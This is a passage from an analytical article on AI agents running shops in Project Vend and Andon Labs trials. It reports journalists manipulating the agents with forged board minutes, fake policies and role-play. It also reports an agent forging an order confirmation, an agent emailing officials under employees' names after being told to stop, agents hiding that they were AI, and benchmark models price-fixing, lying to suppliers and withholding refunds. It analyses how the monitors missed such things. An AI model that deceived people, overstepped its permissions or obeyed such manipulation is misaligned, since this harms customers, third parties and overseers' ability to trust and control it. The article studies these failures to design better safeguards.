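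An employee named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg". According to Anthropic, a colleague then claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague next proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO of the business.

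Petersson tells the last part differently. He says Mihir persuaded Claudius that people were voting on who should be CEO, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the day after he won. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to "wrest control back" and give it to Seymour Cash, whom they had already chosen as CEO. Both accounts could be true if the overseers asked Mihir to step down. Where they conflict, I would trust Anthropic's, because it is earlier and Petersson was telling a funny story from memory.

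The overseers could reverse the result because winning had given Mihir very little power. Claudius could have asked for his approval and followed his instructions, which might have lost the shop some stock. But Claudius had no tool for rewriting its own system prompt or disconnecting Seymour Cash, which only the people who ran the software could do.

An ordinary Slack poll would have prevented the episode, since each account gets one vote and a program counts them. Claudius was poorly suited to running the vote because it accepted whatever totals people reported. It was just as vague about who held which office. Another of Andon Labs' agents set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Journalists in the newsroom trial later used forged board documents against Seymour Cash. A safer design would keep the list of people who can give an agent orders in a file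 that the agent can't edit, and the software would check each sender's account against that list.

### How Andon Labs watched its agents

Seymour Cash was there to protect the shop's money. Andon Labs had a separate system for spotting misbehaviour, which it described in its August 2025 report. The firm had only seven machines, so employees could read almost every Slack conversation with customers. But the agents also produced far more reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another than people could read.

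Andon Labs therefore ran oversight agents alongside the shopkeepers. These are language models instructed to look for clear misalignment or obviously harmful content and report it in real time. To save money, each one reads only a short run of messages, called a window, and the windows overlap. Suppose each window holds 20 messages and a new window starts every 10 messages. The first covers messages 1 to 20, and the second covers 11 to 30. Any two messages up to ten places apart appear together in at least one window, but no window includes both a promise made in message 5 and the breaking of that promise in message 300.

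The firm says the main weakness of these oversight agents is that they lack context and often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent that had assured a customer an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent wrote itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it. A model that read only the forwarded email would probably have seen a normal confirmation. To expose the lie, it would have needed to see that the agent had sent the email to itself, or to check with the supplier.

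To catch problems that develop slowly, Andon Labs periodically exports the agents' whole history and has a reasoning model search it for misbehaviour. The history is too long for the model to read at once, so the firm splits it into overlapping chunks as large as the context window allows. It also asks the agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions, and it reads the notes they believe are private.

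| Method | What it can miss | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|
| People reading Slack | Reasoning, tool calls, and anything that happens while nobody is reading | Only if someone steps in before the action takes effect |
| Oversight agents | False statements and plans that unfold over many messages | No, they send reports to people |
| Later review of whole logs | Facts that aren't in the logs, such as whether a supplier received an order | No |
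| Daily reflections and "private" notes | Motives that the agent doesn't write down | No |
| Blocking or editing replies, which Andon Labs had begun to try by mid-2025 | Anything the checking model accepts | Yes |
| Human approval of emails and purchases | Promises that need neither an email nor a purchase | Yes |

A live report arrives in time to stop some actions but not others. A special order takes days, so an employee who sees a warning in the morning can still cancel the order, but a warning about a discount at the checkout comes too late.

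The published incidents suggest that gates stopped most of the mistakes that were caught in time. A human reviewer held back the email to MIT, and the final purchasing step prevented the sale of the $5 MacBooks. The Happy Hour ended after someone asked the agent about its finances. Andon Labs doesn't credit an oversight agent with preventing any of the incidents in its report. But the firm built those agents to find problems, and they may have found several of these examples.

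The monitors' findings also depend on what people count as a problem. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the monitoring had turned up "nothing concerning", and a few minutes later Backlund described the forged confirmation. Backlund thought it was somewhat concerning but not outright deception, though the host thought it was getting close to it.

The founders have also described the monitoring in different ways. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes a blog post in which they say they would rather be the first to run such businesses "while monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces". When Latent Space asked how they got through so many logs, Backlund said that they skimmed them, had models read them occasionally and were "probably missing some things". The two descriptions are consistent only if monitoring an interaction means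 keeping a record of it. A full record helps people work out afterwards what went wrong, but a warning in it can't prevent harm if nobody reads it.

### The refunds nobody answered

A gate also needs someone to operate it. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once they didn't respond for some time while customers were asking for their money. The shop's CEO agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, treated this as a catastrophe. The report doesn't name the agent, but it was probably Seymour Cash.

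At 7:09 p.m. the agent wrote in its reasoning that it faced an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS". Task 442 was blocked, and more than 30 minutes had passed with "ZERO labor response". The agent then declared its payment system annihilated and its customer operations destroyed. Andon Labs says the agent produced many similar passages during the crisis and a large number of notes and tasks with almost no practical meaning.

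The gate stopped the agent from paying refunds itself, but the agent had no sensible way to wait for an answer. A human shop assistant would have told customers that the person who handled refunds had gone home and would deal with them in the morning. The agent instead kept checking the blocked task and describing it in stronger and stronger language. Andon Labs warns that in extreme cases this sense of urgency stops agents from using their tools efficiently, so one unanswered request can disrupt the rest of the business.

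The agent's instructions probably made its language more extreme. Andon Labs lists the CEO's use of words such as "empire" and "nuclear" as concerning, though it found no matching actions. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the prompt had asked for a vending empire, which the report doesn't mention. The agent therefore had good reason to talk about an empire, though it may have come up with "nuclear" itself. The language also grew more extreme when agents wrote to each other. When a customer suggested selling gym memberships, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent promised its CEO a proposal within two hours, and the CEO hailed an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION".

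If the CEO in the refund crisis was Seymour Cash, it had helped to create the backlog. Seymour Cash approved nearly nine in ten requests for leniency, refunds tripled, and each refund added work for the people handling the manual step. Anyone who adds a step that requires a person should work out how many requests it will receive and who will answer them in the evening.

A simple automatic reply from the refund tool might have prevented the crisis. It could have confirmed that the tool had received the request and given a time by which a person would answer. The agent could have passed this on to the customer and moved on to other work. If the deadline passed, the software could have alerted a second employee. The report doesn't say how the crisis ended or how long the customers waited.

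### Checking before quoting

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most effective changes it made. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before it replied. In phase one, for example, Claudius might have offered a customer a desk lamp for $40 by Friday because that seemed plausible. Under the procedure, it would check sellers' websites, find that the lamp cost $50 plus $8 postage and would take nine days to arrive, and base its quote on that. Claudius quoted higher prices and longer waits as a result, but its offers were more realistic.

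Anthropic jokes that it had rediscovered bureaucracy, and describes procedures and checklists as a kind of institutional memory. The comparison fits a language model rather well, because an instruction in the system prompt stays in the context window at every step, and the agent can follow it without remembering the reason for it. Claudius's own resolution to stop issuing discount codes, by contrast, lasted only days, perhaps because it dropped out of the context window.

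A price on a seller's website is also harder to change by persuasion than a second agent's decision. A customer with a sad story could get an exception from Claudius, and Claudius could get one from Seymour Cash, but the lamp would still cost $50. The customer could still persuade Claudius to sell it for less or to skip the search. Anthropic describes "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it did this by prompting, which is weaker than software that blocks a quote until the agent has supplied a cost.

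Procedures also cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Seymour Cash looked up wholesale prices before it proposed the onion contract. The prices were fine, but the contract itself was a problem. A checklist for product requests would not have covered how to count votes or whether Claudius could hire a security officer. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents still needed a great deal of human support, both to stack shelves and to get them out of "sticky situations" with customers.

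### The model or its tools

The success of the procedures bears on a dispute about who was at fault for the first month's mistakes. Anthropic had blamed them partly on too little scaffolding and partly on Claude's training as a helpful assistant. Vedomosti goes further, arguing that Claudius shouldn't be blamed for neglecting cost prices, because the people who built the inventory system had left them out.

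The founders deliberately kept the scaffolding light. In the simulation that preceded the shop, they wanted to know whether a model was intelligent enough to run a business without specialised help. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that it was useful to know if a model got confused by something as trivial as a repeated reminder to use its tools. The programme's host, Nathan Labenz, said he would do almost the opposite if he wanted to make money. He would give the agent a summary of current stock and recent sales, restrict its choices, and have it do one small job at a time. Petersson had a similar idea for a machine that would fill most of its slots with products that reliably sold and leave perhaps five for experiments. Backlund agreed this would help a lot, but thought the real world was too messy for a fixed workflow to handle everything.

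The missing cost prices are the strongest case for blaming the tools, since even a more intelligent model couldn't recover a number that wasn't in the records. But the model was also partly to blame, because Claudius had a tool for keeping notes, and a person in its position would probably have written down what the tungsten cubes cost.

Other failures are harder to blame on the tools. Petersson pointed out in the same interview that a model may correctly say that something is illegal when asked directly, yet fail to notice when somebody tricks it into doing it. Backlund had found that Claude usually resisted tricks that took only one or two messages, but when people spent ten or more messages building up a story, it believed them every time. Claude had the relevant knowledge in these cases, but the conversation seems to have kept it from applying that knowledge, and a better search tool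 wouldn't have changed that.

A fixed procedure might help, though. Before accepting an unusual deal, the software could ask a fresh copy of Claude that had read none of the customer's messages a simple question, such as whether a snack shop should sell a truck for $1. Like Seymour Cash, the fresh copy would be the same model as Claudius, but it wouldn't have spent the night talking to Claudius or heard about the customer's hard luck. If Petersson is right about the gap between what models know and what they do, much of Seymour Cash's weakness may have come from sharing Claudius's conversations as well as its model. This is a guess, and the software would still need a way to recognise unusual deals.

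Newer models have since made the CEO, Seymour Cash, less necessary. Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the office shop was running on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. Claudius handled everyday requests, while Seymour Cash had moved on to its own projects, including a mystery box it wanted to sell. This supports the view that the model was a large part of the problem, though the founders had also been improving the set-up for a year.

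People still need to design the tools, even with better models. Backlund said in the same interview that models were very bad at working out which tools they needed. When he and Petersson let agents build their own systems for a simulated vending business, the agents produced elaborate databases full of things they didn't need and didn't improve them later. An agent like that could easily build a detailed inventory system that leaves out cost prices.

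## The newsroom trial, with a spending limit and forged documents

By the autumn of 2025 Claudius had dealt with difficult customers for months, but most of them worked for Anthropic, which made it. In mid-November Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which Anthropic describes as "an adversarial environment we didn't control". The trial lasted three weeks, and the shop started with $1,000. The main record of the trial is *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) by Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine.

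The newsroom tried two ways of controlling what Claudius could buy. In the first week, when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a person had to approve every purchase. After that it ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as CEO, and it could place orders of up to $80 on its own. In both versions Claudius set the prices, which went straight to the touch-screen where customers paid.

The second arrangement doesn't quite match Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the journalists tested the set-ups from phases one and two, but in its own offices the phase two agent had no payment interface. Either the newsroom agent had wider permissions than Claudius had at Anthropic, or a person completed the small orders without reviewing them. Globes also gives the $80 figure, but its article is a version of Stern's, so it isn't independent evidence.

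### The first week

At first, only a handful of journalists could write to Claudius, and it was strict with them. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", refused to sell cigarettes because of age limits and licensing, and had doubts about underwear. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 colleagues.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. This took her hours and more than 140 messages. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", during which everything in the machine would be free from noon until 2 p.m. on Monday.

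Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, cited a fake Journal policy on disclosing people's identities in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking the policy and demanded that it "stop charging for goods". Claudius set every price to zero. It had no easy way to check whether the policy existed, but it could have recognised that giving goods away would not protect anyone's privacy.

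Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. They all arrived, and Claudius gave them away, though the Journal later returned the PlayStation. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns and pepper spray. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there for her.

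Stern writes that Claudius was by then "more than $1,000 in the red", although the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. A refund for the PlayStation, which sells for about $500, might explain the difference.

If the larger figure refers to cash, the shop's balance had fallen below zero. Anthropic's published phase one prompt told Claudius that it would go bankrupt at that point, but the newsroom shop continued into its second version. Software in one of Andon Labs' other shops rejected orders that cost more than the balance, but Stern's article doesn't explain how the newsroom shop's balance could go below zero.

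### An approver with a story to write

Stern herself had to approve purchases in the first week, which she mentions in passing ("Yes, me again") in a list of Claudius's duties. If the process worked as she describes, the PlayStation, the fish and the wine all needed her approval. But she writes that Claudius approved them, and she doesn't mention any decision of her own.

The claim that she let these orders through is therefore an inference, and any account of her reasons is a guess. She would have had good reason to, because she had agreed to find out what the agent would do, and refusing its strangest orders would have ended the most informative part of the test. Letting the agent buy a PlayStation would also make a better story than stopping it. She had no obvious stake in the shop's profits, and if Anthropic or Andon Labs had put up the $1,000, a bad purchase cost her employer nothing.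 Approving the orders would not have been improper, since Anthropic had invited the journalists to cause trouble.

Human approval is only as strict as the reviewer chooses to make it. Stern probably didn't want weapons delivered to her office, and her article mentions no stun guns or pepper spray arriving. The wine did arrive, although a shop needs a licence to sell wine, just as it does for cigarettes. This looks much like the lenient review at Anthropic, where Andon Labs, like Stern, had more to learn from the agent's mistakes than from its profits.

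The first week is therefore poor evidence about human approval in an ordinary business, where the approver would be accountable for the money. Andon Labs could have tested approval properly by giving the approver's job to someone whose own budget paid for the stock and letting Stern watch.

### What an $80 limit stops

A spending limit enforced by software has no interest in a good story, and customers can't argue with it. The $80 limit would have blocked the PlayStation unless a person made an exception. (Stern doesn't say what happened to larger orders in the second version, or whether software enforced the limit.)

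The fish and the wine would probably have been allowed under the spending limit, since both are usually cheap, and so would a can of pepper spray and many stun guns. A price limit is weak protection against harm because dangerous things are often inexpensive. Andon Labs would have needed a separate rule sending requests for weapons, tobacco, alcohol and live animals to a person, whatever the price.

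A limit on each order also doesn't limit the number of orders. An agent could place twelve $80 orders in an afternoon, and the $960 total would have left the shop with $40 of its starting balance. Customers could help the agent split a large purchase. A $240 case of wine could become three $80 orders. A console can't be split, but seven $80 gift cards come to $560, enough to buy one.

A daily limit would slow the spending. At $100 a day, an agent needs at least ten days to spend $1,000, which gives people time to notice a problem. It still wouldn't have protected the whole balance in the newsroom, because the second version ran for about two weeks. A limit on total spending caps the damage, but a $300 total would also stop a shop after its first $300 of stock, even if all of it had sold at a profit.

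None of these limits covers stock that the agent gives away. If Claudius had bought $500 of snacks in small orders and then set their prices to zero, it would have lost $500 without breaking the $80 limit. In both versions, the journalists' biggest success was getting everything for free after the shop had already bought the goods.

A limit on losses would deal with this better. The software could add the shop's cash to the cost of its unsold stock, and stop purchases and free offers once the total fell below, say, $800. When a shop with $1,000 buys $80 of snacks, it has $920 in cash and $80 in stock, so the total is unchanged. The total rises to $1,020 if the shop sells the snacks for $100, and falls to $920 if it gives them away. The table compares this limit with the others, each used on its own, for a shop that starts with $1,000.

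| Limit | One $500 console | Twelve $80 orders in an afternoon | $300 of stock given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 per order | Blocked | All twelve go through | Not covered |
| $100 per day | Blocked | One goes through | Not covered |
| $300 in total | Blocked | Three go through | Not covered |
| Stop when cash plus stock at cost falls below $800 | Allowed, until the shop gives it away | All twelve go through | Stopped after about $200 |

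A loss limit depends on accurate records, and the newsroom machine had no sensors. The touch-screen would record a customer who "bought" a drink for nothing, but not one who opened the fridge and took it, so somebody would have to count the stock from time to time. If a shop could have only two controls, a loss limit and a fairly low limit per order would be a good choice. The loss limit caps the total damage, and the order limit keeps one foolish order from causing most of it.

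The trial can't show whether approval by a person or the $80 limit worked better. The limit was introduced at the same time as a new model and Seymour Cash, after the journalists had already had a week of practice. Stern gives no separate loss figure for the second version.

### The forged board minutes

The second version began well. Stern could read the private chat between the two agents, where Seymour Cash reported that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales. Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests.

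Long then returned with a PDF claiming that the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, a type of company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. Its stated mission included "fun, joy and excitement among employees of The Wall Street Journal". She also produced notes of a board meeting that listed people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's approval authority and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending.

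Stern thought the document was obviously AI-generated. Claudius was suspicious at first too, and told Seymour Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and looked like a fraudulent attempt to take over the CEO's authority. Seymour Cash wrote that its "CEO authority stands until proven otherwise" and told Claudius that Long had to get one of four people to confirm the meeting on record. If she couldn't, Claudius was to call the notes a fabrication. In the meantime, it was to accept no orders based on them.

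This was a better response than any the agent gave in the first week, but after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again. Stern doesn't report whether any of the four people confirmed the meeting.

Seymour Cash's test was flawed even before Seymour Cash abandoned it. It wanted "board member verification" from Rob, Ashley, Caitlin and Joanna, and any one of them could have satisfied the test by typing "yes". It seems to have taken the list of directors from the forged notes or from the same conversation. If so, it had already accepted the forgery's main claim, that the shop had a board and these people were on it. Joanna was presumably Stern, and Rob was presumably Barry, who had used the fake compliance rule to talk the first version into giving away goods.

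### Checking who has authority

To decide whether the forged minutes were authentic, the agents asked whether the meeting had taken place and looked for the answer in the same Slack workspace where the forger was writing. They had no source outside the conversation for who could suspend a CEO.

Andon Labs ran the software and Anthropic had organised the trial, so a decision to suspend Seymour Cash was theirs to make. The agents could have checked this with a read-only file of approved accounts, which would also have helped in the vote on the CEO. The file would need an entry for each kind of decision, such as replacing the CEO or ending paid sales. It would also need to identify accounts by something other than display names, which customers had copied in the MacBook trick.

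With such a file, the agents wouldn't have had to judge whether the minutes looked genuine. Claudius would have looked up who could suspend the CEO, found that it was Andon Labs, and seen that the request came from Long, so even a perfect forgery would have failed. Checking a public register would have been less useful, because even if a company with the right name had existed in Delaware, that wouldn't have proved that it owned the vending machine or that Long spoke for its board.

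An agent can't ignore everyone who claims authority, though. Because the machine stood in the Journal's office, the newspaper's real compliance department might have had a good reason to object to something, such as the wine. Andon Labs could have listed one contact at the Journal for such requests and specified what that person could decide. Other people could still raise concerns, which the agent would pass on to the contact, and prices would stay the same until the contact replied. The delay would have done little harm, since the journalists would have kept paying for their snacks.

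Looking up the right person is not enough if the agent can ignore the answer. Seymour Cash had set itself a sensible verification rule and then dropped it. The "suspension" also changed nothing in the software. Both agents kept the same permissions, and Long had no access to the price settings. The agents made everything free themselves because they now believed they should. To prevent this, the price tool would have to reject any change that made everything free unless the right account had confirmed it.

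Andon Labs knew from the vote on the CEO's name that its agents believed people who claimed to speak for others. Its founders had discussed the vote in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that came out before the newsroom trial began. Andon Labs may have left the weakness unfixed on purpose, since the journalists were there to find faults.

Shutdown was the control that did work in the newsroom. Andon Labs shut Claudius down after three weeks, and the agent could not prevent it.

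### A full context window or missing guardrails

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window filled up with instructions, conversations and history, making it more likely to lose track of its goals and limits. Logan Graham of Anthropic added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the public Claude models.

The first explanation fits the timing of events in the first week. The same model refused to buy a PlayStation when a handful of people were writing to it, then bought one after nearly 70 had joined. Petersson similarly told Fortune (2026) that a later agent was good at a single task but became "a bit overwhelmed" when people asked for a hundred things in parallel.

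But Andon Labs' own earlier research gives little support to the idea that a full memory is enough to cause a breakdown. In Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson found only a very weak correlation between full memory and failure, and two of the nine models stopped making sales long before their memory was full. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped after an average of 8 days, although its memory took 32 days to fill. The models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, more than three times the simulation's usual memory cap, so these agents failed with far less text than they could handle.

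That finding is limited because it comes from older models in a simulation where nobody was trying to trick them. Most of the failures began when an agent thought a delivery had arrived early. In the newsroom, journalists' attempts at persuasion filled much of the context window, and 140 messages about Moscow could affect a model in ways that 140 sales records wouldn't. The persuasion accumulated as the number of messages grew, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

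Andon Labs could test afterwards whether the length of the agent's history or its content made it give in. It could show the forged minutes to copies of the agent with an empty history, a long history of ordinary sales, and an equally long history of arguments with journalists. If the copies with ordinary sales gave in as often as those with the arguments, length would be the likelier cause. In the second version, both agents recognised the forgery and then talked themselves out of that conclusion, which weakly suggests that what they wrote to each other mattered as well as how much text they had.

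The missing guardrails are a less convincing explanation for the free goods. Public chatbots' guardrails mainly stop them from helping with dangerous or illegal things, and pricing a soft drink at zero is neither. Such guardrails might have prevented the offers of stun guns and pepper spray, but the same model, with the same guardrails, had refused cigarettes when it had fewer customers.

### Two verdicts

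Stern called the trial a "complete disaster". Graham disagreed, and praised the journalists as the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen". He saw everything that broke as something to fix, and told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. He expected that a model like Claudius would one day make its owner a lot of money.

Stern's verdict on the shop is hard to dispute. The agent's main task was to make a profit, and it gave away nearly all its stock within days. The second version had a newer model and a supervisor, but it also ended with free goods.

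Graham's claim of progress has some support, since the first version accepted a fake compliance rule, while the second at least recognised a forgery and asked for confirmation. But no model older than Sonnet 3.7 ran the newsroom shop, so the trial can't show that earlier models would have done far worse. By June 2026, Petersson was telling Fortune that AI was "zero years away" from running a vending machine operation. The newsroom agents were far from able to do that, so if he is right, the evidence has to come from newer models and later shops.

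The trial was useful as red teaming because it showed that the agents could suspect a fraud and still have no reliable way to settle who was in charge. It is unclear whether the trial led to a fix. Anthropic's December 2025 report covers the newsroom in one paragraph, describes no changes made because of it, and refers readers to the Journal for details.

The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in effect supports Stern's view. Its entry, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, classes the episode as an actual incident rather than a hazard because manipulation of the agent led directly to financial loss. An AI wrote the assessment, and the page says not to report it as the OECD's official view. The assessment also doesn't take into account that the people who set up the shop had invited the manipulation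 and limited the possible losses. Stern reports no injuries and no losses to customers.

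## What happened when later agents were given wider permissions

In 2026 Andon Labs gave several agents far wider permissions than Claudius had in Project Vend. Bengt worked in the Andon Labs office, Luna ran a shop in San Francisco and Mona ran a café in Stockholm. All three could write to strangers and spend money, apparently without waiting for a person to approve it, so their mistakes suggest what Project Vend's gates had prevented. The comparison is rough because the agents used different models and had harder jobs than stocking a fridge.

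### Bengt, the office agent

Andon Labs uses Bengt to try out new ideas quickly. The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of an interview about the firm, says Bengt has unlimited email and spending, internet access, a phone number, a camera and a terminal for writing and running code. The firm's post about Bengt, *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, does not name the model it runs on.

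One of Bengt's tasks was to train a face-recognition model on Andon Labs' employees, and it offered to buy them things from Amazon if they supplied the data. The only source for this is the interview summary. In August 2025 Andon Labs had written that none of its agents had tried to collect sensitive information from customers. Bengt was dealing with colleagues, not customers, and somebody seems to have assigned it the task. Still, the offer shows how an agent can combine permissions, in this case by using purchases to obtain personal data. A person approving the purchases would have seen an order for headphones, for example, but not the photographs Bengt was getting in return.

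Bengt also had to assemble a gym and, having no body, needed to hire someone to do it. According to Progkids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)*, a secondary account, it received eight rejections on Taskrabbit, an app for hiring casual labour, before finding a worker called Vadim on Yelp. Bengt phoned him with instructions and watched him through a camera, without telling him that it was an AI or that it was watching. It paid him ten times the minimum wage and left a good review.

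Vadim had guessed that Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and he had no complaints when Andon Labs called him afterwards. It is unclear from the post whether he had also guessed about the camera. Andon Labs promised that Bengt would disclose both next time.

### Luna, the shop manager

Luna opened Andon Market around 1 April 2026. AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna* says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card, phone, email, internet access and security cameras. Observer reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000. That was about a hundred times what Claudius started with.

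The Ukrainian article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (roughly, "A shop run by artificial intelligence has opened in San Francisco"), which summarises a Bloomberg report, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna, the AI running the shop, had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for busy weekends. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Having a person check each purchase could have reduced the candle orders, but it would not have solved the lack of customers.

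Luna did not always tell job candidates that it was an AI. When one candidate mentioned that Luna's camera was off, it replied that it had no face. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises Andon Labs' explanation that Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. A fixed sentence in every job advertisement saying that Luna was an AI would have removed that choice.

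*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote itself and needed a reminder. Claudius had likewise planned to end discounts and dropped the plan within days, but that cost the shop only a few dollars. If a manager forgets its staff rules, one worker may lose a job over something that another does without penalty.

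It is unclear how much of this Luna decided alone. Petersson told Fortune that the firm's businesses have no human "decision-makers", whereas the Ukrainian summary says that Andon Labs' team decides personnel matters. If that was still true in August, a person must have confirmed the dismissal. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and asking "the Board" about broken tools or uncertain strategy. Asking the Board is useful, but it doesn't ensure that a person approves important decisions, because Luna decides when to ask.

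### Mona, the café manager

Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona, AI manager running Stockholm coffee shop* reports that Andon Labs told Mona to try to make a profit and to be friendly and easygoing. Mona found and chose the baristas, negotiated with suppliers and applied for permits. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but by then less than $5,000 of Mona's budget was left.

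Mona was bad at ordering. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it ordered 6,000 napkins, bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times. One of the resulting emergency deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Sprudge, a coffee news site, notes that Mona also often messaged staff outside working hours.

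Other mistakes affected people who had nothing to do with the café. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. The application system didn't require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use to log in to public services. If it had, Mona would probably have needed a person to log in, and that person might have looked at the sketch.

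Mona then wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Someone told it to stop, but it did the same under another colleague's name. The published account doesn't give the wording of the instruction, so Mona may have ignored it or taken it to cover only the first colleague.

This message would have been easier for a human reviewer to judge than the email to MIT, because anyone at Andon Labs would have recognised the name of a colleague who hadn't written it. Software could also fix the sender's name and add a note that an AI wrote the message.

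### Which of Project Vend's gates mattered

In the table, "open" means that accounts of the agent describe nobody approving the action first.

| Channel | Claudius, phase one | Bengt | Luna | Mona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to outsiders | Simulated | Open | Open | Open |
| Purchases | Made by a person | Open, no limit | Open, $100,000 budget | Open, smaller budget |
| Phone calls | None | Open | Open | Open |
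| Finding workers | None; Andon Labs' staff did physical jobs | Open | Chose staff, whom Andon Labs employs | Chose staff, whom Andon Labs employs |

Removing the check on purchases seems to have made surprisingly little difference. The people who bought goods for Claudius were lenient, and would probably have approved eggs and napkins just as they had approved tungsten cubes. The budget still limited the loss, and the money belonged to Andon Labs.

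The limit on email mattered more, because in phase one a letter to a licensing office under a false name would have reached only Andon Labs. The firm could not have kept that limit for Mona, since a café can't get a permit through simulated email, but it could have handled the permits itself, as it did for Luna's shop.

### How newer models fail in simulation

Claudius lost money because customers could persuade it to do almost anything. Several newer models have misled others, at least in Vending-Bench 2. A model again starts with $500, and Epoch AI explains that the main score is an average over five simulated years. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

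Claude Opus 4.6 finished the solo test with $8,017, and Inc. quotes Andon Labs' finding that it left a promised refund unpaid and lied to suppliers about exclusivity. In the Arena, it agreed with a rival to sell bottled water at $3, and when another machine ran out of KitKats, it raised its own price for them by 75%, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Charging more during a shortage is ordinary business. Sending competitors to expensive suppliers and denying it months later, as Futurism reports the model did, is harder to excuse.

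The scores below are final balances in the solo test. All except Opus 4.6's come from Andon Labs' leaderboard as of September 2026. The conduct described comes from both versions of the test.

| Model | Solo score | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Price-fixing, lies to suppliers, promised refund not paid |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Price-fixing, invented supplier quotes, refunds not paid |
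| GPT-5.5 | Outside the top five | Real quotes, refunds paid, some price-fixing in its first test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top five | Price-fixing, but no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top five | Price-fixing, false quote to a supplier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Broke a price agreement it had proposed |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, almost no refunds |
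| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None given; the leaderboard lists only scores |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less. In a separate set of simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is suggestive at most, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to forming cartels.

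GPT-5.6 Sol was more cunning. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how it persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that cost them $1.50 for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three machines split sales of 300 bottles equally at $2.15, each makes $65. If everyone goes to the cheapest machine, as Arena customers nearly always do, Sol makes $192 and the others make nothing. An owner should worry more about Sol breaking its promise as soon as the others relied on it than about the lower price, which is good for customers.

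(Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) has Opus 5 winning this contest with $11,182. That is also its solo score to the dollar, so the article has probably mixed up the two tests.)

The commentary *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* argues that ability and misconduct have risen together in Claude models. GPT-5.5 is a good counterexample to the idea that winning requires dishonesty. In Andon Labs' first test, it earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while refunding every customer and quoting real prices to suppliers. It joined some price cartels in that test, but in the later contest with Fable 5 it refused every invitation to collude and still finished ahead.

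Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors but did badly for other reasons. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 accepted.

### Gates for an agent that misleads

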